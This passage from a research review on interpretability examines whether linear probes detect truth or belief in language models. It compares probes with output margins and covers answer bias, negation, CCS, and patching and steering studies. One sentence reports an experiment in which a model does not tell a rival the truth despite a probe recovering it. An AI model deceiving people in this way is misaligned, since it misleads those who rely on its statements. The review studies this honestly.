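The correction didn't carry over well from one prompt to another. Cut-offs fitted on one wording gave accuracies of 77% to 83% on wordings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offsets were two standard deviations apart. Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When asked to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, larger models sometimes reversed the two, and no cut-off can correct a reversed ranking. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.03, which is an almost complete reversal.

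Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset comes from pretraining and disappears as models grow. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which had not yet been trained to please people, already had an offset of +2.6 and answered YES almost every time. So that training, one of the reasons for expecting hidden knowledge, isn't the source of the offset. In the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model, the offset was close to zero.

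### Three regimes

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together suggest why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Moving the cut-off or changing the prompt |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Low | About as low | Nothing that reads the existing activations |

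They checked the scheme on a task that a probe can't solve by judging how a sentence sounds. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must say whether it ends at a given position. Every false position was the true end point of another path, so a probe that saw only the position couldn't tell true from false and scored 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. This shows that the probe doesn't find a verdict in every set of activations. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Because the margin still ranks so poorly on these short paths, a new cut-off could do little. They are therefore closer to concealment than to miscalibration, and the probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than its lead on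 the logic task. The offset therefore explains least on the task with the strictest control, at least in this very small model.

On the logic task, the probe's lead over the margin shrank as models grew:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
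| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

For the 4B and 8B models, the forced choice was already about as good as the fitted cut-off. The 8B model did worse in free text because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies, and each of these counted as an error.

The remaining gap between probe and margin is small but probably real. It was 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, and the 95% confidence intervals just exclude zero (at 8B the lower end is 0.0001). In the 82 cases where the 4B model answered wrongly, a probe trained on other proof structures picked the right answer 63.4% of the time. Overall, that probe was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the model. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the task leaves little room for a larger gap, and a harder task might show one.

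All of this evidence comes from synthetic tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the largest in use. Villuri and colleagues show that the offset predicts the answers and that correcting for it helps, but they didn't shift it inside the network, so they don't show which part of the computation produces it.

### What a probe should have to beat

A gap can look much larger than it is if its two sides are measured differently. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model could recognise hazards in clinical cases and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does. This appears to be the difference between the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and the 45% detection rate of the model's answers, which caught 65 hazards and missed 79. Unlike AUROC, the detection rate depends on a cut-off,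 so the margins by which the model preferred one answer to another could have an AUROC as high as the probe's even though its answers missed most of the hazards. Calculating that AUROC would show how much of the 53-point gap only a probe can close.

The margin exists only when a model chooses between fixed answers, and many experiments on hidden knowledge let the model write freely. Villuri and colleagues also tested free writing. They asked models to write the conclusion of an argument and trained probes on the activations to predict whether it was correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it seemed complete. Two language models judged correctness. For the 4B model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947, and the probes reached only 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which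 is easy to see from the text alone.

The way researchers mark the answers can also create a false signal. Villuri and colleagues first marked a conclusion as correct if it contained enough of the expected keywords. That mark depends partly on the text's wording and length, so a probe that picks up on these will predict it well. Under the keyword marks, the activations predicted correctness nearly as well as the visible features did (0.856 against 0.870), and this success carried over to new proof structures. Under the judges' stricter marks, the share of conclusions marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the activations predicted correctness much less well than the visible features did.

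This doesn't invalidate the results of Orgad and colleagues, who used other tasks and found that a probe could pick the right answer from 30 answers to the same question. Their trivia answers are also less likely to fail because they are fragments. But researchers can conclude little from a probe's accuracy on free text until they compare it with the accuracy of judging answers from the text alone.

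Other recent comparisons with simple baselines have also found small differences. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted how sensitive a model was to misleading shortcuts in physics problems with an AUROC of about 0.76. A score fitted to the entropy of the model's output (how widely it spreads its probabilities) reached 0.727, and with only 135 groups of problems, the difference could easily be due to chance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt. The improvement was larger, 7.4 points, for telling whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. That fits the idea that activations are more useful for predicting what a model will do than whether it is right.

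### Answer bias beyond one small model

Language models often have a fixed preference for one answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where Yes was right and its accuracy on questions where No was right, so a model that always answers Yes gets zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. Some preferred Yes and others No. Hasan and colleagues looked only at answers, so their result can't show which of the failing models had a good underlying ranking.

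Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested a correction for bias toward particular answers on 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the log probability of each option over 100 questions in which each option was correct equally often, then subtracted that average from the option's score on all the other questions. On a set of yes/no questions about short stories, this raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, and that of the instruction-tuned version from 86.6% to 88.7%. Almost all of the original gap in how well the two versions seemed to understand the stories was therefore due to bias in how the base model answered.

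Most of the gains were smaller. The correction did almost nothing for Llama 3.1 8B on questions with four options, and larger and instruction-tuned models had less bias before correction. As in Villuri and colleagues' experiments, the correction also had to be refitted each time. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused a correction with a different prompt or a different model from the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefits in only about one case in ten.

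A more direct way to estimate a bias is to replace the question with a meaningless placeholder such as "N/A" and see which answer the model favors. Correcting for the bias this way worked poorly in both studies. It brought Qwen3-0.6B only to 55.9% on the logic task and lowered the base Llama model's score on four-option questions by around ten points or more. The bias evidently depends on the content of the prompt, so researchers can't measure it once and apply the same correction to every prompt.

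### Gaps that a new cut-off does not close

Multiple-choice questions are a harder test, because a model can go wrong in more ways than leaning towards YES. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The gap in accuracy between the first probe and the model's own answers depended heavily on the subject. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe led by 19.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and by 29.3 points on questions that test for stereotypes about age, but by only 0.2 points on science and technology questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU.

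The gap almost disappears on questions that are mainly about facts, which is a problem for the idea that models hold many facts they don't express. The stereotype questions suggest another explanation. In about half of them, the right answer is that the question can't be determined from the text, but Llama chose this option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe trained on such questions can learn how often that option is right, information that a model seeing one question at a time has no way to get.

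On maths word problems, Qwen 2.5 7B got 47.8% right when it had to pick one of four answers immediately, and the probe got only 2.5 points more. The model got 91.6% right when it could write freely. Most of the information behind that improvement was in neither the logits nor the activations when the model answered immediately, presumably because it needed to write out its working first.

Park and colleagues also tried to close the gaps. Their method, KAPPA, edits the activations so that the second probe's scores match the first's, which pushes the model towards the option that the first probe favours. It raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the first probe's 76.3%. The edits did not mainly push along the directions that set the logits of the answer symbols, so KAPPA does more than adjust the scores at a late stage. Park and colleagues compared it with other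 ways of changing activations or combining layers, but not with a simple correction of each option's score. The probes transferred poorly between most datasets, although those trained on TruthfulQA helped with the age questions.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes a case where a simple shift in the scores clearly doesn't correct the models' answers. The models have to answer each question from the evidence supplied with it, even when that evidence contradicts common sense, for instance by showing that smoking prevents lung cancer in a fictional world. Ding and Zhang trained a probe only on questions that agree with common sense. On 80 that don't, it was right at least 96.9% of the time for all eight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Platt scaling, which refits both the cut-off and the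 steepness of the probabilities, changed their accuracy little.

Asking a different question did recover the answer, without looking inside the model. When Ding and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A" as two labelled options, it was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the ordinary Yes/No question. This supports the broad form of the second view, that the trouble lies in producing the answer, but not the narrower claim that one misplaced cut-off is to blame. The two-option question may also be easier, since it states both possibilities and asks only for a comparison.

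Ding and Zhang's evidence for the probe is less solid than its score of 96.9% suggests. They concede that the labels it learned from partly coincide with the format of the question. To rule out simpler explanations, they built stricter items that separate a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation. On these items, the probe and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's own answers were both right every time, so the best-controlled items show no gap between them. Probes also transferred poorly between five wordings of the questions, averaging 67.2% accuracy.

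### The gap in ranking

A constant offset can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results either, because K depends only on how the answers to a question rank. In Villuri and colleagues' terms, the average 40% gap in K is concealment, and it is far larger than the 0.008 gap between probe and margin in an 8B model on the logic task. The models were of similar size, so the difference is probably due to the task. The logic questions contain everything needed to answer them, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts that a model has to recall.

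A bias that varies from one answer to the next could change the ranking. If a model scores well-known names higher, a famous but wrong author may outscore the obscure correct one. A probe could learn from its labelled training pairs to discount fame, whereas P(True), the best of the output-based scores, had no such training. This is Casper's objection applied to ranking instead of calibration.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the probe's training, so the labels can't simply have taught it who wrote a particular book. At most, they taught it how to read information the model already had. We still don't know whether the logits contain the same information, because the comparison gave labelled examples only to the probe. A fairer test would train a classifier on the logits using the same labelled pairs and compare its K with the probe's.

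## The case that probes do not measure belief

The third view questions what a probe's score measures. A probe learns to predict labels that record what is true, not what the model believes, so a perfect detector of belief would mislabel statements wherever the model is wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model may never have learned where Bissau is, or may have learned it wrongly. In either case, a probe that classifies the statement as false is correct but has not detected a belief of the model's.

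Some sceptics also suspect that probes detect some property that the true statements in the training data happen to share, rather than truth itself.

### Statements with "not" in them

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this suspicion on Azaria and Mitchell's probes. They retrained the probes on three of the last layers of a larger model, LLaMA 30b. On unseen topics of the original kind, the new probes' accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated statements from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. Anyone who believes a statement should disbelieve its negation, so a probe that detects belief should stay accurate on the negated statements.

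| Accuracy on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, some negations in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies, no negations in training | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, some negations in training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

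Probes trained without negated statements did worse than chance in five of six cases. A score of 37% is still informative, because reversing every verdict would give 63%. The probes seem to have classified many negated sentences as if the "not" were missing. Adding negated statements from the other topic helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but stops doing so in even slightly different sentences.

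### A direction for truth and a direction for association

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for this failure, and a remedy. They collected statements on six topics, along with their negations, and approximated each activation vector (mostly from Llama 3 8B) as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average vector for the set the statement comes from, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The method fits two direction vectors, t_G and t_P, to the data.

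Among affirmative statements, the true ones differ from the false ones by 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore learns something close to t_G + t_P. How well it separates negated statements depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally long, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the probe gets the order backwards, which would explain the scores of 37%.

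The second direction, t_P, can be interpreted as tracking whether the underlying affirmative claim is true, even when the sentence negates it. The product τp is +1 for "The city of Bhopal is in India", which is true and affirmative, and also for "The city of Bhopal is not in India", which is false and negated. Only t_G tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

When Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. Their classifier, which uses t_G and corrects for negation, was right 93.9% of the time on topics not in its training data. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same data got 94.6%, so a balanced training set was enough for the probe to generalize to new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann's second attempt was much less balanced, with only 550 negated statements added to about 16,000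 others. They also probed the last layers of their model, whereas Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart.

The new classifier's advantage was clearer on text unlike its training data. In one test, Llama played characters such as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. Bürger and colleagues sorted 208 replies by hand and kept the 104 that were clearly lies or clearly honest. The classifier labelled 93.8% of these correctly, compared with 79% for the ordinary linear probe. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and its accuracy fell only a few points on German translations.

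These results answer the objection about negation fairly well. Something in the activations flips when a "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a probe can find it. But the results don't rule out other properties that flip the same way, such as being widely accepted. One of the paper's own tests also partly supports the sceptics. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on one subject can therefore score well partly by using features that are unrelated to truth on other subjects.

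### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data can't fully solve this problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, which excludes claims such as "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase." Among settled statements, the true ones are mostly also widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected whether a statement was both true and commonly believed would score almost the same as one that detected truth alone. The two would differ most on disputed questions, where there are no agreed labels and a reliable probe would be most useful.

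The argument is strongest for properties close to truth, such as scientific acceptance. Researchers can separate some other properties from truth, such as being widely believed, by using common misconceptions, which are widely believed but false. Park and colleagues' probe did well on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but it was trained on questions from the same test and could have learned to give popular answers lower scores. A stronger test would be to train a probe only on ordinary facts and then check whether it rejects the misconceptions.

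The probability a probe outputs may also differ from the model's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices using tips from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing every tip, but the forecasts don't express the uncle's opinions. Similarly, training rewards a probe for turning activations into correct probabilities, whatever role those activations play in the model. One test they propose is to tell the model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, then check the probe's score for "The ball drawn is purple". The prompt alone determines the right score, which is 0.4.

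### Consistency without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, does not need statements whose truth is settled, because it trains on consistency between opposite statements instead of on labels.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using pairs of simple sentences such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes met the consistency requirement almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50%, the lowest possible for CCS, and 57%. At layer 56, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", and its average score was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. Subtracting each group's average vector should have kept the probes from using that difference, but they had a hidden layer and could tell the groups apart in other ways.

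Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the problem is general. Take any feature h that gives each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. Now define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two terms that CCS minimises become

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

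The second term of the loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe achieves the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any chosen set of answers, another probe has the same loss and gives those answers.

The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that such a probe could be linear. Which feature CCS finds depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested how easily something other than the answer could stand out. They compared CCS with two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data, neither of which uses the consistency requirement.

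In the first experiment, either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each film review prompt. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The two standard methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. CCS's results varied with its random starting point, and a substantial number of its probes predicted the added word perfectly. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the paper's experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

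In a more natural version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion, though with an instruction-tuned version of T5 the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her view several times. The experiment shows that the methods missed the sentiment of the review, but not that they found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler explanation in a footnote. Each pair of prompts ends in "positive" or "negative", and the probe may only register whether that word matches the one in Alice's opinion.

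In a third experiment, the prompt never states Alice's answer to the final question, so word matching is a less likely explanation for the results. Alice correctly identifies the topics of several example texts, but she always gives the wrong answer for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they remained fairly accurate on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answer.

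CCS was also sensitive to the wording of prompts in which the researchers had planted nothing. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally improved the accuracy of the unsupervised methods, but the effects on other models were less consistent. Without labels, researchers have no principled way to decide which prompt brings out the model's knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to avoid crude distractions such as "Banana" but to have trouble with simulated beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so further consistency requirements won't necessarily single out the model's own beliefs. The experiments with Alice only partly support this hypothesis about what models represent.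 The results are much stronger evidence against unsupervised methods than against the supervised probes that most recent studies of hidden knowledge use.

### What would count as a belief

A probe's failure doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. Some critics argue on other grounds that it can't have any, because all it does is predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Representing what is true could likewise help a model predict text. They add that accurate beliefs aren't useful in every environment, so whether language models have them is largely an empirical question.

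In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | CCS on simple sentences and their negations, at 50% to 57% |
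| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, rewordings get the same verdict, and the method works on combinations of statements | Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated statements |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the representation works across subjects | A probe that works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it decides what to write | The reversed tips, which the uncle never acts on |

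The two probe designs that Levinstein and Herrmann tested fail in opposite ways. Azaria and Mitchell's design was over 80% accurate on scientific facts but gave incoherent verdicts for sentences with negations. The CCS probes gave a sentence and its negation opposite scores, but those scores were almost unrelated to whether the sentences were true. Meeting one condition is therefore little evidence that a probe meets the others.

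Herrmann and Levinstein defend the accuracy requirement, even though beliefs can be false, by comparing the problem to learning to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The listener has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can look for mistakes only once communication works. Researchers could similarly validate a probe on easy facts and then use it to find a model's false beliefs.

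That plan requires the probe to measure the same thing on questions the model gets wrong as it does on easy facts, which is a strong form of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false can differ between affirmative and negated statements about the same topic. Bürger and colleagues' analysis weakens that evidence, because the direction t_G is common to both kinds of statement. Their analysis doesn't address the fourth condition, because they didn't change the activations to see how the model's output would respond.

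### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that earlier work makes three mistaken assumptions. Most probes treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line, with no category for statements the model has no opinion about. Most also treat the researchers' labels as a record of what the model knows, and read only the last token.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own classifier, sAwMIL, examines every token of a statement. Training first finds the tokens whose activations best distinguish one class of statements from the rest. It then keeps only those in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fits a linear probe to them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three such probes, for true, false and neither, and combined their scores into three probabilities. Conformal prediction then turns these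 into a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A set with two labels means the classifier is uncertain.

They tested the classifier on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because a model can't have learned anything about a place that doesn't exist.

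Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even with a conformal step that let them abstain. These probes also transferred poorly between the three subjects, as did Bürger and colleagues' method. In some settings the probes did worse than asking the model directly, although the models were also biased and tended to overuse one answer. sAwMIL performed best overall and transferred best.

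Part of sAwMIL's lead comes from training on examples of "neither", whereas with the true/false probes that class had to be identified from the uncertainty of their outputs. An ordinary three-class probe that also trained on "neither" did about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token. The lower scores for Bürger and colleagues' method are consistent with its 94% accuracy, because the new test added a third class and included obscure facts, such as what the drug PR-104 treats.

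Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't opposites, and infer that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. The training method alone would produce some of this effect. Each probe has to separate its class from the other two, so if the three classes were equally far apart, the directions for "true" and "false" would be about 120 degrees apart instead of 180. The result fits there being a third class better than it supports any particular relation between truth and falsehood.

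They also tested the fourth condition, use, which most probing studies do not. They gave a model the start of a true statement, shifted its activations along the "true" direction and against it, and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to the correct ending was 0.439 standard deviations for sAwMIL and 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' direction, but only 0.155 for the direction from the average false vector to the average true one. At least some truth directions therefore affect what a model writes, including one that had transferred poorly as a classifier.

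The new classifier no longer has to call every statement true or false, but it doesn't solve the problem of Bissau, because its labels for true and false statements still come from databases. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the database's label, not the model's opinion. If a model had firmly learned that Bissau is in Congo, training would still push the probe to answer "false". The "neither" class raises a similar doubt, because a probe could recognise "Staakess" and "Marbate" as unfamiliar names without detecting any judgement about the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that the invented statements need checking against more natural examples of things a model doesn't know.

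### False answers that look like recall

Familiarity may also explain much of the success of probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that the resulting answer can be true or false. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which can lead a model to write, correctly, that he studied in Chicago or, incorrectly, that he was born there. An error about an obscure person is different because the model has little to recall and more or less guesses a city.

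To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the tokens naming the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that the answer relied heavily on what the model had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

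Existing detection methods distinguished Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the range was only 0.48 to 0.69, with the low end no better than guessing. A model fine-tuned to refuse only the questions it would get wrong also did worse on associated errors, refusing 33% of the questions behind them compared with 82% for unassociated errors.

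A detector can easily score well overall despite this weakness, because only 16% of Llama's errors were associated. With an AUROC of 0.9 on unassociated errors and 0.6 on associated ones, its overall AUROC would still be about 0.85. The weakness matters more for the subjects that people ask about most. When Cheang and colleagues grouped subjects by the traffic to their Wikipedia pages, associated errors made up 1% of Llama's answers in the least popular group and 14% in the most popular, where they accounted for more than a quarter of all errors.

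Some of the evidence for a shared mechanism follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the subject, so naturally this attention matters as much for those errors as for correct answers. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, corrupting the vectors at the subject's tokens and at the last token, which also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. The poor detection scores are even stronger evidence, because the definition did not require them.

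Bürger and colleagues' remedy doesn't obviously help here. Their t_G separates "Bhopal is in India" from "Bhopal is not in India", which make opposite claims about the same association. An associated error pairs a subject with something that is related to it, but not in the way the statement claims. The six topics contain few such errors, because most of their false statements pair things that have little to do with each other, such as Indium and the symbol As.

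The studies of hidden knowledge that compared answers to the same question are a better reply. Gekhman and colleagues' probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the model knew something about the subject, and in the Volvo B58 example it ranked the correct answers above the strongly associated "BMW". Those results suggest that activations carry some information about which association fits the question, even if a detector that compares answers to different questions can't detect it. Nobody has yet reported K for associated errors alone, which would show how often a probe scores Honolulu above Chicago as Obama's birthplace when the model writes Chicago.

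## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe may read information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the output, which *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls epiphenomenal. In that case, it is doubtful that the information counts as the model's knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition for a belief is also that the model uses the information, and testing this means changing the activations to see whether the output changes.

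One experiment gives some reason to expect language models to use the truth information that probes read. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear near other true ones, and false near false. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. In this toy model, at least, that separation improved predictions of later tokens.

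### Patching and steering

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the computation continue. If the output moves towards that of the first run, it depends on something in that activation. Steering adds a chosen direction d instead:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Researchers apply the same test to stated confidence and to awareness of being tested.

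The probe's own weights can be a poor choice for d, because a good direction for reading can be a poor one for steering. Suppose activations have only two numbers, which average (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, and some unrelated feature adds the same random amount to both numbers. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the unrelated feature. Suppose also that later layers depend only on the first number. Adding the difference between the averages, (2, 0), to the average false statement turns it into the average true one. Adding (1, −1) raises the probe's score by just as much but moves the first number only from −1 to 0, so later layers get half the change.

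*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared the directions that probes use to detect which values a text emphasises with the average shift in activations when a model writes such text. The two kinds of direction were almost perpendicular.

A positive steering result needs controls, because any large change to a model's activations alters its output somehow. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which tried to steer empathy, required steering to have a larger effect than random directions, to affect the targeted quality more than a related one, and to leave the text coherent. Even a result that meets these conditions shows only that the model responds to the change, not what the direction represents. Steering may also create activations that never occur in normal use.

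A null result is harder to interpret because the direction, layer, token or strength may be wrong, or later layers may cancel the change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but weak steering never got a model to tell a rival the truth in 1,000 trials at each strength. If steering worked more than 0.3% of the time, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be below 5%. This rules out all but a tiny effect at those settings, but stronger steering or other directions might still work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered models whose answers carried over errors from their written reasoning. Steering along any single direction changed this behaviour in at most 5% of cases, while strong steering along eight directions together changed it in 14 of 57.

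### Making a model treat false statements as true

The best-known positive result is from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of Llama 2 models. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They also negated some statements and joined others with "and" or "or".

True statements are usually more likely as text, so a supposed truth direction might only track likelihood. In negated statements, however, the more likely text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.95 for the Spanish translations but −0.89 for their negations. As a control, Marks and Tegmark assembled 10,000 non-factual texts that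 ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on these texts did well on the plain translations but worse than chance where truth and likelihood diverged. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where that information affects the answer. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced the model's activations on this prompt, one at a time, with those from a prompt that had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". The activations that affected the answer were at the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the end of the prompt. A full stop carries no information about cities, so its activation probably summarises the statement before it.

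They then added a truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones. With D standing for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, they measured

effect = (D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model treated steered false statements just like true ones. If D were −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.5 for steered false ones, the effect would be 1.1/1.4, about 0.79. The table shows results on the Spanish translations, which none of these directions had been fitted to.

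| Source of the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

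A direction fitted to sentences about cities made the models misjudge Spanish vocabulary, which would be hard to explain if the direction had captured only a quirk of those sentences. This supports the view that models have and use a general representation of truth. The three methods classified the translations about equally well, but their effects in making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true ranged from 0.31 to 0.85. If Marks and Tegmark had tried only the ordinary probe, they might have concluded that the model made little use of the information.

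The last row complicates these results because a direction for likely text, which is a poor guide to truth, still achieved 0.70 in one test. Nearly all the true translations were also likely text, so the test can't show which property the model relied on. Repeating it on the negated translations would help distinguish the two. The prompts also asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, so the experiment shows that models use the probe's direction when judging a statement, but not whether they use it when writing one.

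### Steering towards truthful answers

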